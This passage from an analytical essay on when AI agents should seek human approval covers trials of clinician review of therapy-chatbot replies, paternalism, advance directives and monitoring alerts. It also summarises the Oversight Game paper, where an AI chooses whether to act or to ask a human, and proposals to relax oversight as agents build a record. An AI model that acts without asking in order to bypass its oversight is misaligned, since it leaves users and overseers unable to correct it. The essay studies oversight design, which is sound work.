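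Raters who don't know which group a client was in would measure the first outcome by reading a random sample of conversations and counting the harmful replies that reached clients. To see whether clients got help, the researchers could record whether those in trouble spoke to a clinician or someone close to them within a week. To see how people fared, they could measure distress, loneliness and relationships after one month and six months. They should also count the good replies that clinicians blocked and the clients who gave up waiting.

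Rare harms are the main difficulty. A standard approximation, which McCarthy and colleagues adapted for their own estimate, gives the number of people needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose approval prevents a quarter of each harm, close to the 27% in the earlier invented example.

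| Harm | Rate without review | Rate with approval | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving an inappropriate reply | 12% | 9% | about 1,700 |
| Becoming clearly more distressed within a month | 5% | 3.75% | about 4,300 |
| Attempting suicide | 0.1% | 0.075% | about 224,000 |

The 12% is the highest rate possible given that staff corrected 13 replies among Therabot's 106 users. The other rates are invented. Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients in each group because they were looking for a large difference in something clinicians did often.

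Even the estimate of 224,000 people per group is optimistic, because most suicide attempts have causes other than a chatbot's reply. If bad replies contributed to only a tenth of attempts and approval prevented a quarter of those, attempts would fall by 2.5%, and each group would need about 25 million people. No clinic could run a trial that large. A realistic trial would use harmful replies and distress as its main outcomes, and it could miss either an increase or a decrease in suicide.

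The 2 a.m. message would be easier to study than suicide, because regret is far more common. A company could randomly assign consenting users to an agent that sends such messages at once, one that asks for confirmation, or one that holds them until morning. A month later, researchers would ask every user whether they were glad about what happened and whether the friendship had survived. They should also ask friends who agree to take part, since a user may be glad to have sent a message that badly hurt the friend who received it.

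If 20% of users regret the outcome when the agent sends at once and 15% do when it asks first, each group needs about 920 people who have made such a request. If only one user in 50 makes one during the trial, the company must enrol about 46,000 people in each group, or 138,000 across all three groups. Twitter enrolled more than that in its six-week experiment.

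## Weighing protection against autonomy

If such a trial found that fewer people regret their messages when the agent asks them first, that would be a good reason to ask the user. It wouldn't justify asking the user's sister instead, because adults are entitled to send messages they will regret.

Autonomy here can mean a person's freedom to run their own life, including their friendships, or an AI agent's freedom to act without approval. If the 2 a.m. user has to confirm the message to Alex, the agent has less autonomy and the user is delayed by a few seconds. If the sister has to confirm it, the user may also lose control over whether it is sent.

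| Who must confirm | What the agent can't do alone | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Send the message | A little time |
| The sister, without the user's agreement | Send the message | Privacy, and perhaps the decision |
| The sister, whom the user chose while calm | Send the message | The same, but by earlier choice |
| A clinician checking a chatbot's reply to a client | Send the reply | A quick answer |

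Most users can get around the sister's veto by opening the messaging app and sending the message by hand. The rule would take far more freedom from someone who can't type and relies on the agent for every message, because that person couldn't get around the veto as easily.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that they will be better off. Sending the message to the sister for approval because the user might regret it meets all three conditions. Holding it to protect Alex doesn't meet the third, because the reason is to prevent harm to someone else, so holding it for that reason needs a separate justification.

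Soft paternalists accept interference only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily, while hard paternalists sometimes accept it even when the person is doing so. The usual example comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him choose, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection.

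A soft paternalist could hold the 2 a.m. message long enough to remind the user that Alex's father died on Tuesday. If the user understands this and still wants to send the message, the agent sends it. A hard paternalist could keep holding it on the grounds that losing Alex would be bad for the user.

In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's version of the soft view, that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to establish whether it is. Asking the user to confirm fits this view well, since the interruption ends as soon as the user answers. But Feinberg was writing about the state, and people can stop using a company's AI more easily than they can leave a country.

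The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the user wants to keep the friendship and expects a harsh message to bring an apology, the agent can point out that Alex may stop writing. If the user wants the friendship to end, an agent that blocks the message is claiming to know better than the user what the user should value, and a few months of messages are a poor basis for that claim.

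### When someone else should decide

Mill's exception for people too agitated to reflect gives the best reason to involve someone else in a crisis. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, a conceptual paper with no data, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that oversight requires the ability to examine one's own demands and sometimes restrain them. A person in a manic episode may well have lost that ability, and asking the same person again won't restore it.

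The exception could easily become too broad. Most people who end a friendship are upset, and many of them can still think clearly. If any sign of anger were enough to bring in a relative, adults would lose control of the decisions they care about most.

A suicidal crisis is different because death is irreversible and the wish to die may pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that, since we know we are prone to depression, we would all agree to short interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and to try to treat the depression. This argument supports contacting somebody who can assess and help the person, but not giving a relative a lasting right to approve that person's messages.

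Harm to other people can justify outside review even when the user is calm. Mill held that people are accountable to society for conduct that damages others' interests. But he added that legitimate pursuits often cause pain, as when one candidate wins a job others wanted, and that the losers have no right to be spared it. Similarly, Alex may suffer badly if the user ends their friendship, but has no right to keep the user as a friend. Sending a threat is not a legitimate pursuit, and neither is sending a fortieth message after Alex has asked for no more contact.

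Mill also thought the law could place a special restriction on someone previously convicted of drunken violence, without restricting other drinkers. Similarly, a service could require outside approval only for users who have repeatedly sent threats.

According to the encyclopedia, Mill held that the burden of proof falls on those who would interfere with adults of sound mind, but that with children it falls on those who oppose paternalism. This gives parents a strong claim to confirm an AI's actions before it takes them, though the claim is weaker when the task concerns a teenager's ordinary quarrels and fails when the parent is violent.

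### What asking someone else costs

Competent adults make painful choices for good reasons. Suppose a woman decides to stop speaking to parents who belittle her. She may cry for weeks and sometimes regret it, yet still think she was right. If her AI agent asked her mother to approve the message ending contact, it would give the decision to someone with a strong interest in refusing. A neutral reviewer would know too little about the family to decide for her.

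Fewer regrets also wouldn't prove that she was better off. As the encyclopedia points out, a person's good may include making her own decisions, in which case taking one away is itself a loss. Many followers of Kant reject all paternalism towards adults, however mistaken their choices, but one can count this loss without accepting such an absolute rule.

In his discussion of poisons, Mill accepted warning labels, because no buyer could wish not to know that a substance was poisonous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poisons "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. A warning about Alex's bereavement is like the label, while requiring a clinician to approve every sad message is like requiring the certificate.

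Enough extra steps can also turn a warning into a ban. Mill argued that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from prohibiting it. One confirmation screen leaves a user free to send a message at 2 a.m., but ten screens with an hour's wait between them would come close to a refusal.

Asking someone else to confirm also reduces the user's privacy, even if that person approves at once. The sister has to read the message, and perhaps the quarrel that led to it. Alex loses privacy too, since the quarrel may include things Alex told only the user. This loss is permanent, whereas the agent can still send a held message the next morning.

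Delay does the most damage when the message is a request for help. Someone might ask an agent to tell a friend, "I can't cope tonight. Can you come over?" A detector could easily flag that message and hold it for approval by the sender's sister, who is asleep. Messages that ask for help should therefore go out without anyone else's approval.

### Agreeing in advance

If people decide while well who may be asked later, the lack of consent is a weaker objection. Psychiatry has used this idea for decades. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person records the treatment and support they would want in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, they also instruct clinicians to treat them even if they refuse at the time. This is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law has provided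 for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

Many people who might use self-binding directives support them. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In the survey, 77% thought it a good idea for an advance plan to apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the supporters who explained their answer, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 opponents who explained theirs, 40% said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid.

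About 36% of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained in hospital, compared with 25% of the opponents, so compulsory treatment hadn't put people off the idea. But only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Also, Gergel and colleagues asked about care plans, not about an AI contacting a relative.

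The best trial evidence concerns directives that record a person's preferences without overruling them. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of 394 adults in France who had been hospitalized involuntarily in the previous year. One group could write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone who has experienced mental illness and is trained to support others. The other group received usual care.

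| Over the next 12 months | Offered help with a directive | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Used it in a crisis | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

The fall in compulsory admissions is large (95% confidence interval 4 to 22 percentage points). Yet only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, so much of the benefit may have come from planning or from meeting the peer worker. The trial can't separate these effects. It supports helping people plan for a crisis but gives no evidence for overriding what they say during one.

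People may also leave out their most important limits unless someone asks about them. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* cites an audit of 424 ordinary crisis plans in England, only 2.4% of which included a refusal of any treatment. In studies where people had help with their plans, about three quarters included one. An agent should therefore ask users directly whom it must never contact and what a contact may read.

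### When someone withdraws consent

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, while she is well, tells her agent to ask her brother before it sends any resignation letter she writes after a sleepless night. Months later, after three nights with hardly any sleep, she tells the agent to resign for her and leave her brother out of it. This may be the refusal she planned for, or she may have a new baby keeping her awake, a better job to go to, and a brother she has fallen out with since she made the plan.

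Under a self-binding directive, her objection wouldn't count. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people can't revoke these directives in the circumstances for which they wrote them. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, argue that advance instructions should be able to override current preferences, because otherwise the instructions fail when people need them most. The UN committee on disability rights takes the opposite position. Gergel and colleagues report that it rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

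*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises the further difficulty that these contracts usually apply while the patient is probably still legally competent. Acting early can prevent a full crisis, but it means overruling someone who may be able to decide. A clinician can at least examine the patient, whereas the agent has only her words, the time of day and perhaps some sleep data, which can't show whether mania or a crying baby is keeping her awake.

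A workable compromise is to separate the hold from the disclosure. The woman could agree in advance that the agent will hold a resignation letter for 24 hours even if she objects, but will stop contacting her brother as soon as she tells it to. It could then ask a second person she had named, or wait. If she still wants to resign the next day, the agent sends the letter. This is close to Feinberg's temporary intervention, and it avoids telling her brother something she can't take back. The delay might still harm her, for example if the new employer needs an answer that night, so she should be able to send the letter herself.

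Danger to life justifies a commitment that holds even if the user later objects. She could agree in advance that the agent will alert her brother if she is in a suicidal crisis. The agent should make an exception if she objects that he is dangerous, because it can't safely dismiss that objection as a symptom.

There should also be limits on what people can sign away. Mill argued that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justifies letting people make their own bargains. An agreement about an AI agent is far less extreme, but it should still expire, perhaps after a year, and the person should be able to change it freely while well. The person should also set it up in private, because a controlling partner could pressure her into letting him approve her messages.

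### Whether monitoring makes people go silent

People may be less honest with a chatbot that can alert someone, even a contact chosen in advance. NDTV raises this worry but gives no figures. Four academics objected to a wellbeing robot that their employer could monitor, which is a reason to take the worry seriously, but their objections don't show how many users would hide a crisis or move to another chatbot.

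A user can easily switch to another AI by opening a second app, which takes seconds, or by running a freely available model on a home computer, where no company can read the conversation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people in serious danger would tell a chatbot about it if it sent no alerts, and that the chatbot would persuade 10% of them to get help. With alerts, 25% of those who keep talking get help. The benefit of alerts would disappear if 600 people stayed silent and got no help, because 100 people would then get help with or without alerts.

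| People who stop talking because of alerts | People who get help |
|---|---|
| No alerts, so nobody stops | 100 |
| None | 250 |
| 200 | 200 |
| 600 | 100 |

The alerts would therefore do more good than harm unless 60% of these people went silent. If those who left turned to an unsupervised chatbot that made one in ten of them worse, and each person harmed offset one person helped, the limit would fall to about 43%. It could be lower still if the people who leave are in the most danger. Someone with a violent partner, for instance, may have the most to fear from an alert and also need help the most. The example also leaves out the far larger number of people who are sad but safe, and who may also stop talking about how they feel.

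To test whether alerts make users less open with a chatbot, a company could at first offer them to a random half of consenting users, then survey everyone confidentially about what they had kept from the chatbot and whether they had used another one. Outside researchers should run the survey, since people who fear an alert may not answer the company honestly. Counting flagged conversations wouldn't be enough, because the number could fall either because fewer users were in crisis or because fewer disclosed it.

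### The Oversight Game

If asking too often drives people away, an agent needs a way to learn when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to model this as a repeated game between an AI and a human. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
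|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The AI's action goes ahead | The human can allow, replace or stop it |

The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what would make an AI defer when nobody can force it to.

Their main result depends on the two players sharing part of what they want. Write the value of the game to each player as

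V(AI) = Φ + U(AI) and V(human) = Φ + U(human).

Φ, called the potential, is the part the AI and the human share. U(AI) depends only on how the human behaves, and U(human) only on how the AI behaves. If the AI switches from asking to acting while the human's behaviour stays the same, U(AI) doesn't change, so any gain to the AI must come from a rise in Φ, which benefits the human equally. The human's total can then fall only if U(human) falls. Overman and Bayati rule this out with an "ask-burden" assumption that U(human) never falls when the AI asks less. Under these conditions, whenever the AI gains by acting without asking, the human doesn't lose.

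The assumption is doubtful for emotional matters because people can value being asked. Suppose skipping a question saves time, which raises Φ by 1, but the user loses 3 from not being consulted about words sent in their name. The AI gains 1 and the user loses 2 overall, even if the user would have approved the message.

A second result applies if both players receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If they have any way of playing that never leads to an unsafe action, one such way needs the least oversight. Neither player alone can reduce the oversight further without making the outcome unsafe.

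Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and kept 30 of them for the final test. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. This is impressive, but the human was also a language model, and the simulation guaranteed a safe result whenever the AI asked at a risky point and the simulated human oversaw it. Real doctors caught only about a third of faulty drafts, so even an AI that has learned when to ask relies on a person who may miss the error.

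The designer must also specify which actions are unsafe, which is much harder for messages between friends than for a smart lock. As in the off-switch game, Alex's feelings count only if the designer includes them.

Overman and Bayati do allow the players' interests to differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ) when the AI gains by acting without asking. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, the value they use in a simpler simulation, the limit is 400κ. A difference of 0.1 per step could therefore allow a loss of up to 40, the same as the lost friendship in the earlier example of when asking is worthwhile. The guarantee is weak unless the AI's and the user's rewards are almost identical.

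### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Some proposals would drop approval requirements once an agent has a good record. For emotional harm, a good record means that the agent's messages rarely lead to serious regret or distress, and this takes a long time to establish. If n messages in a row cause no harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless messages in a row, or 125 years for a user who sends two risky messages a month. If people notice or report only a third of the harm, it takes about 9,000 messages in a row with no reported harm.

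A company could combine the records of many users and reach 9,000 in a day, but the average might hide how often the people at greatest risk are harmed. If one message in 1,000 causes harm overall, and all the harm falls on the 2% of users who are in a crisis, then one in 20 of their messages causes harm (assuming all users send the same number of messages). Good results for everyone else would be a poor reason to stop asking users in a crisis for confirmation.

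Relaxing approval for particular kinds of message makes more sense than relaxing it for the whole agent. An agent could stop asking about changes to dinner plans but still ask before it ends a friendship. The company could keep measuring regret in a random sample of consenting users. It should bring back approval requests if regret rises or if it replaces the underlying model, because the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

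Approval by another person needs a different rule, because it restricts the user as well as the agent. A parent may reasonably ask to see fewer messages as a teenager gets older and shows good judgment, but adults shouldn't have to earn that freedom. If the 2 a.m. user chose the sister as an approver while calm, the user should be able to remove her as an approver the next time they are calm, whatever the agent's record.
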